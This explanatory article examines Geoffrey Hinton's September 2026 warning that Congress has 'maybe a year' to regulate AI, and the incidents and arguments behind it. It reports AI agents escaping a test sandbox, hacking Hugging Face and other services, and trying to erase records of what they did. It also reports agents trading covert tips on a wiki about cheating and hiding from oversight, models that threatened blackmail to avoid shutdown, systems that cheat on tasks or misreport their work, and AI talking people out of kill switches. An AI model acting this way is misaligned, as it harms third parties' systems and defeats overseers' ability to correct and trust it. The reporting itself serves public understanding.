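# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 warning to Congress that about a year remains to set limits on AI

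## Who Hinton is and why senators were asking about AI in September 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who was born in London in 1947 and spent most of his career as a professor at the University of Toronto. Almost every AI system now in use relies on neural networks, his field of research, and on methods he helped develop. On 16 September 2026, he told US senators at a private briefing that they had "maybe a year" to regulate advanced AI.

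A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the rules the network follows. The network produces an answer for each example, and an algorithm called backpropagation measures the error and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats over enormous quantities of data. Others had derived versions of backpropagation earlier, but a 1986 paper by Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed the wider field how much a network could learn this way. With this method, engineers choose the data and the measure of error, but they cannot simply read off from the finished weights what the network will do in a new situation.

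For a long time, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. That changed in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. Google bought their company the next year, and Hinton split his time between Google and the university for a decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Hinton's share of the Nobel was chiefly for the Boltzmann machine, a neural network from the 1980s that uses ideas from statistical physics to learn patterns in data.

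Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words affected the company, which he said had behaved responsibly. So he came to the Senate with unusual standing and no employer in the industry. But LeCun, who has much the same credentials, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, and knowing how networks learn does not make anyone good at predicting when a given capability will arrive.

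### The terms of the debate

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It may be well behind newer models within a year. In early September 2026, the newest frontier model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched on 3 September.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or acting on other computers. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that goes wrong may already have changed something on somebody else's machine. Companies can run hundreds of agents at once, and press reports often call such a group a swarm.

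*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody in this story claimed that it existed yet. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who called the briefing, uses a looser definition. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him describing a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control." The second half of his description is a separate idea, *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Either might occur without the other, because a very intelligent system might remain correctable and people might be unable to correct a large group of middling agents.

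### Two incidents with OpenAI's agents

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used public repository of AI models and datasets, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in, and took the answers from a live database. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

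Over the following week, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, two of which they had only read from, and Modal Labs, another technology company, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too. Fortune (2026) confirmed Modal's account. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* later reported that some of the models had tried to delete or alter records of what they had done.

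Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face or leave the test environment. Their hacking is not surprising by itself, because the test asked them to hack and OpenAI had removed protections that its public products carry. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added monitoring.

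The incident prompted more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, to publish a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not say that it should be slowed yet.

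The second incident began in May, lasted about two months and became public on 4 September. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents traded tips on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages.

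"Hijacked" is perhaps a strong word for part of this, since anyone may edit the wiki. But the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London classed as attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description, but not that the agents were its own. Its 5 September statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, refers to "our agents" writing to several internet sites. The wiki episode did far less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it is arguably more informative because it weakens the most comfortable explanation of the July break-in. Olejnik's point was that this kind of misbehaviour may not be confined to tests in which a company has told its models to attack things.

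Lawmakers were angriest that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki. Its staff had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters' sources. The company said it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) that it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things. It was right about the lack of a standard. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, found no US legislation that required disclosure, whereas the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. After the Hugging Face break-in, House Democrats Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused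 to answer.

Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent OpenAI seven questions on 9 September and gave it until the 24th to reply. He asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and an explanation of how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. He also asked about the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, but set terms that limited them to about a week of the agents' activity and a few days in its offices. Another question was why OpenAI had then released Astra, a model that OpenAI itself had said was harder to monitor than the previous one. Only OpenAI had the information to answer these questions, and a senator cannot compel answers by letter.

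### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." The post had more than 100 million views within a day. Two colleagues who had not resigned backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

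Coxon had spent about three years as a researcher at the two companies, only four months of it at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it hard to read the warning as an attempt to talk up the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would later mean "you have to cut corners". The resignation was evidence of what people inside these companies believe and of the incentives they work under, but it did not expose a hidden accident. Readers who think those people are wrong about the technology will find little in it to change their minds.

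Four days later Coxon's former chief executive partly agreed with him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Amodei wrote that this was beginning to happen across the industry and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but thought a more capable swarm with the same flaws could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

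The remedy was milder than some of the headlines. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He set out three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of an employee, checking its safety practices and reporting incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
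- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. It could not do the same with the second, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. This is largely why the argument moved to Washington.

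Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both endorsed the essay the same weekend. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives of leading American AI companies publicly calling for a global slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would pause more often while developing new models, and that the state of AI safety was part of the reason it had delayed its stock market listing until the following year, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Politicians to Humanity*. A company that expects no slowdown risks little by endorsing one that would bind everyone, but lawmakers could no longer say that the industry was united against slowing down.

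### Congress on the eve of the briefing

The Senate had been in recess through all of this and returned on Monday 14 September. By then dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, but Solender (2026) found in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that leaders did not appear to be in a hurry. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, on 3 November. Irwin had counted about three Senate working weeks before the elections and five after them, in the "lame duck" period when the outgoing Congress mostly finishes unavoidable business. The House planned to sit for four more days before its members went home to campaign.

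Republicans controlled both chambers, and neither party had settled on a plan. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that several bills were in circulation but none had nearly enough votes to pass. President Trump was calling the whole issue a "hoax". Senators who attended the Republican policy lunch that day said that AI regulation had not come up in any depth.

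No general federal law governed frontier models or set safety standards for the companies that build them. Ordinary criminal law still applied, and Blumenthal had pointed out in his letter that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime. But no agency was capable of investigating a serious AI incident, as J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained to Common Dreams. State laws did not fill the gap. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws in force in the US would not have covered either of OpenAI's incidents. Sanders, Casar and others had been asking for public hearings since the summer, but in early September Irwin could find no committee preparing to hold one.

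## What happened at the briefing and how it was reported

Sanders wanted a public hearing but could not call one, because committees hold hearings and Republicans chaired every Senate committee. Any senator can book a room and invite colleagues, however, and Axios reported on 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, that Sanders was doing so. He had sent senators a "Dear Colleague" letter, a circular between members of Congress, announcing a private briefing on Capitol Hill on Wednesday 16 September, from 4 to 5 p.m. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue," he wrote.

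Sanders's letter gave the subject as "this recent incident and the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity." It is unclear which incident he meant, but in the passages Axios quoted, he had just pointed to Coxon's post, so he probably meant the resignation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, a preview published the next day, took him to mean the break-in at Hugging Face and the wiki episode. Semafor also tied the briefing to recent security incidents. Sanders's choice of speakers suggests he wanted senators to hear about more than the resignation.

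*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, accurately called the event a "closed-door session". Common Dreams incorrectly called it a "hearing", at which a committee questions witnesses on the record, sometimes under oath, and normally publishes a transcript. The Next Web thought that privacy would relieve senators of some of the pressure to perform for cameras. That seems right, especially for Republicans, who could ask a worried question without publicly contradicting a president who called the whole issue a hoax. But nobody outside the room can check what the experts told the senators, or whether anyone challenged them.

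No AI company was on the list of speakers. The Next Web contrasted this with the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. Those forums were also held behind closed doors, so the difference was the guest list. Sanders had some reason to leave the companies out. The Next Web noted that OpenAI was pressing Congress that same week for binding national safety rules based on standards it says it already meets. Meanwhile, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) was spending against state regulation, with money from OpenAI's president.

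The Next Web went too far in describing the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. They had no AI product to sell, but one co-founded an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, and all three had warned for years that people might lose control of AI. The briefing was bipartisan in that Sanders invited both parties, but the panel had nobody like LeCun to argue that the danger is overblown.

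### The speakers, and Sanders's earlier events

Neither the quoted parts of the letter nor the previews listed a topic for each speaker, so readers can only infer the intended topics from the speakers' work.

Hinton was there to make the general case for limits on AI. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams, and few other scientists could get senators to listen to such an estimate.

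Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Of the three, Tegmark had the longest record of asking for specific government action.

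Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, was the only speaker who had investigated one of the summer's incidents. She was among the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in, on terms that OpenAI had set. The Next Web thought her invitation mattered because senators might learn about monitoring from her. Two outsiders searching the internet had found the wiki activity, and six research groups had just reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more undisclosed sites. A senator who heard this from an investigator might worry more about who is watching the agents than about how capable they are. Cotra had also published views on AI risk before the briefing. Common Dreams cites a 2022 analysis in which she argued that unchecked development would probably end in a "full-blown AI takeover", and her 2023 estimate of a roughly 50% chance that AI would be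 making most of the important economic and social decisions by around 2040.

Sanders had already brought experts before an audience at least twice. On 18 November 2025, he and Hinton held a public discussion at Georgetown University in Washington. Combs reported for The National, in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, that they mainly discussed work. Hinton argued that AI differs from earlier disruptions because people who lose their jobs to an AI as smart as they are will have no other jobs to move to. Sanders asked whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were worried about mass unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are," Hinton answered.

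By spring the discussion had turned to extinction, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a panel of about 75 minutes that Sanders livestreamed from the Capitol on 29 April. The panellists were Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a fourth from Tsinghua University. Sanders compared the AI industry to "a runaway train with no brakes". He recalled that in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and complained that the Senate had since had "no serious discussion" of it. According to Broadband Breakfast, all four panellists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's 10–20% estimate were not overstated, and Tegmark put the odds higher.

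The September briefing looks like an attempt to address that complaint by bringing the experts to the senators. The April panel is better documented because anyone could watch it.

### What is known about the hour itself

There is no transcript, and no public record shows how many senators attended, how many of them were Republicans, or what they asked. Three days after the briefing, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), a Fox Business article, still described it as a "bipartisan Senate briefing". That is weak evidence that members of both parties attended, since every preview had already called the invitation bipartisan.

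It is also unclear whether House members attended. Sanders had written to senators, but a Korean newspaper, drawing on NBC News, reported that Hinton met members of both chambers. That is plausible, since Sanders's main ally on AI legislation, Greg Casar, sits in the House.

It is also uncertain whether the senators discussed a pause in AI development. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that this would be among the topics. Axios had written more loosely that Sanders, the lawmaker behind legislation to pause AI development, was bringing that debate to senators. The Next Web's article is not very reliable on this point, because it was published with an editing note still in the text that a detail about the pause was "worth confirming before publication."

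### The exact words, and where Hinton said them

It has become common shorthand that Hinton told senators they had "maybe a year". Strictly, the words on record come from after the meeting.

The Korean report *안전장치 시한 고작 1년?* (roughly, "Only a year to set up safeguards?"; 이, 2026) has the fullest version of the quotation, relayed from NBC News through the Yonhap news agency. In it, Hinton says after the briefing that Congress "probably" has about a year to put safeguards on AI in place, "but not much longer than a year" (translated back into English). The Korean adverb translated here as "probably" can also mean "maybe", so this version is consistent with the English one.

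Two other reports agree on the setting. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article for HuffPost Greece, writes that Hinton gave the warning as he left the closed meeting. The Turkish journalist Kaya (2026), in *"Yapay zekânın babası"ndan insanlığa ürküten uyarı*, also places it after the meeting. Both quote the equivalent of "maybe a year" in Greek and Turkish respectively. Their agreement is weak corroboration, because all three reports may well rely on NBC's report of the same remark.

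Hinton probably told lawmakers much the same thing at the briefing. 이 writes that he did, and it would be strange for him to give the press a deadline he had kept from the legislators it applied to. But the quotation comes from his remarks to the press, and there is no way to tell whether he was more careful or more emphatic in private.

The headlines left out an important second half of Hinton's answer. "Maybe a year" on its own could be read as an offhand guess. By adding "not much longer than a year", Hinton indicated that he was unsure of the exact figure but fairly confident that it was not three or five years. He gave recursive self-improvement as the reason, and said that AI would get out of control unless people did something.

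In the same account, Hinton calls the Hugging Face break-in a "small Chernobyl". The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) has nearly the same phrase, "mini-Chernobyl", but attributes it to "one commentator" and applies it to a whole string of incidents. The unnamed commentator may be Hinton, or several people may have made the comparison. The Korean article is not reliable on every detail. It dates the news of the break-in to August, but Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed it in July.

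### What the speakers said in interviews

Other remarks Hinton made that week are easy to mistake for part of the briefing. Two days before it, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton considered loss of control a significant risk and regarded experts' estimates of its likelihood as guesses. This is a good reason to take the word "maybe" literally, since someone who thinks experts are guessing at the odds is unlikely to have calculated a date.

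He also told CNN in an interview that a kill switch for AI would not hold up in the long run, The News International reported. On the day of the briefing, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the news agency AFP that AI needs international controls as strong as those on nuclear weapons. The Korean article puts the two men's comments side by side, but Bengio was not one of Sanders's announced speakers.

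Tegmark sounded hopeful when he talked to Fox News Digital after the briefing. He said lawmakers were taking the risks of AI more seriously, and he called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. Cirrone summarised Tegmark's view as that concern over AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Part of the evidence was that Sanders had appeared at a conference that same week with Steve Bannon, the far-right media host and former Trump strategist. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* also reported that the issue was gaining momentum in both parties.

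Tegmark could judge the mood among the senators who came, but he has campaigned on this for years and has an incentive to say the campaign is working. The senators who accepted Sanders's invitation to hear about the dangers of AI were presumably among the more worried already. The alliance with Bannon was also not new. Combs noted that Bannon and Hinton had both signed a petition in October 2025 against the "reckless development of superintelligence". CBS News contrasted the momentum in Congress with a president who wanted AI to go faster. A better test of Tegmark's claim would be whether any senator who attended changed position, but the coverage contains little evidence about that.

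### How the claim changed in the retelling

Hinton was talking about how long Congress has to put safeguards in place, not predicting when AI would escape human control, which could be much later. Suppose people would lose control of AI in four years, and the safeguards would take three years to write into law and build. Congress would then have one year to start, and a newspaper that reported "AI out of control within a year" would be wrong by three years.

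Some outlets made roughly this mistake. Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), published in the Indian language Malayalam on 21 September, has an English summary in which Hinton warns that AI "could bypass human control within a year". The same claim appears in Malayalam in the browser tab title. In the article's headline, the year is the time left to bring AI under control, which is closer to what Hinton said. People who found the story through a search engine probably saw the wrong version.

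The Korean article has a milder form of the problem. In its opening sentence, Hinton warns that people could lose control of AI if they do not put safeguards in place within a year. He did say both that Congress had about a year and that AI would get out of control unless people acted. Combining these statements is a fair reading of what he meant, but it links them more firmly than the quotations do.

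Turkish headlines left out what the year was for. Kaya accurately summarised the remark as the time left for measures to keep AI under control, but the headline presented it as a frightening warning to humanity: "Maybe only 1 year left!" Demirel (2026), in *Nobel ödüllü Hinton'dan yapay zekâ için bir yıllık uyarı*, put a similar line, "There may be only one year left", in quotation marks as if those were Hinton's exact words. The sentence beneath it mentions safety measures and Congress. Both headlines kept the "maybe" in some form but added "only", and someone who read no further could easily conclude that a Nobel laureate had said humanity had a year to live.

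The Washington Sun erred in the other direction. It wrote "maybe a year" in its summary but "a year or two" in its first sentence, which is hard to reconcile with "not much longer than a year". The difference matters for Congress because one year from the briefing is September 2027, less than nine months after a newly elected Congress takes its seats, while two years would cover most of that Congress's term.

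HuffPost Greece gave several versions of the warning on one page. The headline says there is "a year maybe" to set limits. It also reads as though Hinton said this in the closed session, while the text just below it reports that he said it as he left. The AI-generated summary that follows omits the "maybe" and adds that Hinton proposed a law to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models, to which Senator Rand Paul objected.

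That proposal was a bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The dates alone show that the summary is wrong, because Paul objected on the Senate floor on Tuesday 15 September, the day before Hinton spoke at the Capitol. The summary also fits badly with the doubts about kill switches that Hinton expressed to CNN, although someone could hold those doubts and still favour a law requiring them. HuffPost Greece did attach a notice warning readers that the summary might contain inaccuracies.

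## Why Hinton says about a year

Hinton gave no calculation for "maybe a year", but he pointed reporters to recursive self-improvement. According to Kaya, he stressed that AI can now help create more advanced AI. Most of the rest of the argument comes from his other interviews and a paper he co-signed. If each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, the models could at some point be capable enough to resist correction, or to persuade people not to attempt it. Rules have to be in force before that point, and they take time to make.

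### AI has begun to do AI research

Hinton has used AI for AI research. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), recounts a 6 October podcast interview in which he described returning to the wake-sleep algorithm, a method for training neural networks that he had worked on 30 years earlier. He discussed a half-formed idea with one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model found a problem with it, suggested an experiment, ran it on a small dataset and then recommended a larger one. The new results came back within minutes. A round like that used to take about a week with a graduate student, so Hinton very roughly estimated a speed-up of nearly a thousand times.

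That doesn't make research a thousand times faster, because a person still directs it. Hinton chose the problem and judged whether the results meant anything. If coding and running experiments used to take 80% of the time on a project, and everything else took as long as before, the whole project would go about five times faster, which is still a very large change.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case more carefully. Its co-authors include Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper came out on 28 September, 12 days after the briefing. It reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, but that people have to step in because current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. This first step of Hinton's argument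 is the least disputed.

### Why each generation might come sooner

Recursive self-improvement needs more than AI that helps with research. The help has to grow faster than the research gets harder.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Better software also lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or run them faster. But discoveries in any field tend to become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against these gains.

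The paper captures the balance between the two in a single number, *r*, the "returns to research effort". A simplified version shows how it works. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and suppose AI does all of the research:

- If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same time as before. Progress is steady.
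- If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows about 2.8 times while the work only doubles. The next doubling takes about 70% as long, the one after that half as long as the first, and progress accelerates.
- If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows only about 1.6 times. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and the acceleration fizzles out.

The argument depends on whether *r* is above 1 and stays there. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, but they rest on limited historical data. The simple version also can't hold indefinitely. With *r* at 1.5 and a first doubling that took a year, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years, so something would have to slow them down.

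Several things could slow AI progress. Experiments need computing power, which software can't create. Some tasks may resist automation. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. At that pace, a company could train at most four full generations a year, however good its researchers were, unless it could keep improving a model it had already trained. Useful data may also run short.

Hinton has an answer to the last of these. In a talk that Fortune (2026) reported in June, he argued that a language model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, so the model can learn from it without new data. He thought models could get "hugely smarter" this way. The argument has merit, but finding a contradiction does not show which belief the model should give up.

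The paper concludes that an explosive acceleration is possible, but that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers in general remain divided about it. Hinton and his co-authors have argued in some detail that it could happen, but setting a deadline also requires some idea of when.

### Why people might be unable to stop it

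The next step in Hinton's reasoning is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will work out smaller goals along the way, and that more control helps with nearly all of them. He told *The Atlantic* in an interview on 24 September that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done" (quoted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma, 2026). His example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide makes a related point about goals that leave something out. He had been making the argument about control for at least a year. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported it from a conference in August 2025.

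Hinton doubts that a kill switch would work for long because he expects a sufficiently intelligent system to talk people out of using it. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’ to stop it from being* (Hogg, 2023) reported this prediction as early as October 2023. At the 2025 conference, Hinton asked the audience to imagine working for a playground of three-year-olds. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him as saying it would not be hard to get around them. The comparison assumes a very wide gap in ability between AI and people, which is part of what he needs to show.

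Hinton has some evidence. Wood reports that, two days before the briefing, he told Australian radio that models in safety tests had learned to deceive and had threatened to blackmail people who were going to turn them off. These tests show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use or whether a stronger model would get away with it. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence on that point because nobody had designed it as a test of disobedience, although OpenAI did regain control.

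Hinton also worries about how companies train models. According to 虎嗅网, reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others) may teach a clever enough system how to pass an evaluation rather than how to behave well. If so, good test results become less reassuring as models improve.

Chan and colleagues connect this with the feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice a problem and gradually lose the expertise to fix it. A system with bad aims could then pass them on to its successors. This seems to merit more attention than the playground, because people might lose control simply by no longer following the work, even if no AI could outwit everybody.

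Hinton has therefore argued, partly by analogy, that people could lose control of AI, but he has only asserted that this could happen soon enough to give Congress just a year.

### From a date of danger to a deadline for law

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt someone. The United States began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, the year after a medicine sold as an elixir killed about a hundred people. Hinton thinks this approach would fail with superintelligence. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told *The Guardian* in an interview summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Chan and colleagues add that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, and that legal safeguards can take years to establish.

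This gives the argument a simple structure:

*deadline = date of danger − time needed to pass, apply and comply with a law*

These figures are illustrative, not Hinton's own. Suppose the danger arrives at the end of 2028. Congress needs three months to pass a law, an agency needs six months to write the rules and hire people to enforce them, and companies need another six months to comply. That adds up to 15 months, so Congress has to start by the end of September 2027, almost exactly a year after the briefing.

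The end of 2028 is not an arbitrary choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee two weeks after the briefing that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by then, as Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, records. Automated research is not the same as loss of control, however, and could come well before it. The result also moves a great deal with the inputs:

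| Danger arrives | Latest start with 15 months of lead time | Latest start with 27 months of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of September 2026 | End of September 2025 |
| End of 2028 | End of September 2027 | End of September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | End of September 2029 | End of September 2028 |

Slow lawmaking moves the deadline earlier just as much as fast AI progress does. If limits took 27 months to put in place and AI became dangerous at the end of 2028, Congress would have had two weeks from the briefing to act. Hinton's expertise helps in estimating when AI might become dangerous, but he has said little about how long limits would take to put in place, which matters at least as much.

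In the illustration, September 2027 is the last date for Congress to start. But Hinton spoke of the time left to put safeguards in place, which could mean that a law has to be passed, or even working, within the year. If so, Congress would have to start much sooner.

In the Australian interview, Hinton said most experts expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade. If it took the whole decade, Congress would have until about 2035 to start under the formula. So "maybe a year" follows from a typical forecast of superintelligence only if the lead time is very long.

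The best defense of the deadline treats the law as insurance against the danger arriving early. Suppose someone thinks the danger will most likely come in the mid-2030s, but sees a 10% chance that it comes by the end of 2028. A Congress that plans for the mid-2030s is accepting a 10% chance of having no law when it needs one. Hinton reasons about risk in general in much this way. He told *The Guardian* that if you were told there was a 10% chance of a bus crashing, you wouldn't get on it. The deadline then depends on how early the danger could plausibly come, and Hinton doesn't need to believe that it probably will come that early. This claim is much easier to defend, though it still needs an estimate of the odds.

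### How Hinton's forecasts have moved

Hinton used to think that AI as capable as people was 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind in early 2023, for reasons that had little to do with recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2023), he estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might have a much better way of learning. Later that year he told The New Yorker that digital intelligences "might already be as good as us" and could share knowledge with one another much better than people can.

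In May 2023 he posted a new forecast of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, saying he had little confidence in it. By August 2025, according to Fox Business, he thought human-level AI could be only a few years off. In the late spring of 2026 he said AI would overtake the best mathematicians within a decade and reach Einstein's level in perhaps 20 years.

Then came a burst of shorter figures. These were about the time left to prepare, so they don't directly replace the earlier ones:

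- On 16 September, Congress had "maybe a year".
- On 6 October, the time left for regulation and safety preparations was perhaps one or two years, in 虎嗅网's account.
- On 13 October, *The Guardian* published his remark that people had only "a couple of years to adapt".

Hinton made these loose remarks to different people about slightly different things, so the apparent doubling of the deadline within a month may not reflect a change in his view. The first and last remarks fit together quite well if "a couple of years" is roughly when the danger might arrive and a law takes about a year to prepare, though Hinton hasn't said he meant this. People who plan around his warning should probably not treat September 2027 as a precise date.

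Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction has changed much less. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that the chance was 10–20% within 30 years, up from his earlier figure of 10%. Puresource News reported that he gave the same estimate at a conference in New York in mid-2026, and by September someone had quoted it on the Senate floor, according to The News International. In a 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, however, Hinton said he personally thought the risk was above 50%, and that the 10–20% figure made allowance for people he knew who thought it was lower.

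Hinton's estimate of the risk, 10–20% over 30 years, stayed the same through two years of rapid progress, so it is probably not a measurement, and he doesn't claim it is. On Australian radio he would say only that the odds were well above 1% and well below 99%. The estimate also can't produce a one-year deadline by itself, because spread evenly it comes to less than 1% a year. The urgency must come from the belief that most of the risk is concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, and that superintelligence may arrive soon.

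Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was harsher. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said on a *New York Times* podcast in September, and he called the extinction estimate "not grounded on science". The first charge is exaggerated but has some basis. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training them a decade later. But he was right about neural networks for decades when most of his field was not. He told *The Guardian* that people had also dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to one another, "and it's all happened". His record suggests that he is better at predicting what AI will be able to do than when the world will change as a result, and his estimate of "maybe a year" depends on both.

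### What Hinton wants done

In May 2023 Hinton had no policy to offer. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he said at a conference, according to Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. He now proposes several policies, but does not propose stopping AI. He told the One Decision podcast that he saw no chance of stopping it, and he also thinks AI is too useful in medicine and education to give up.

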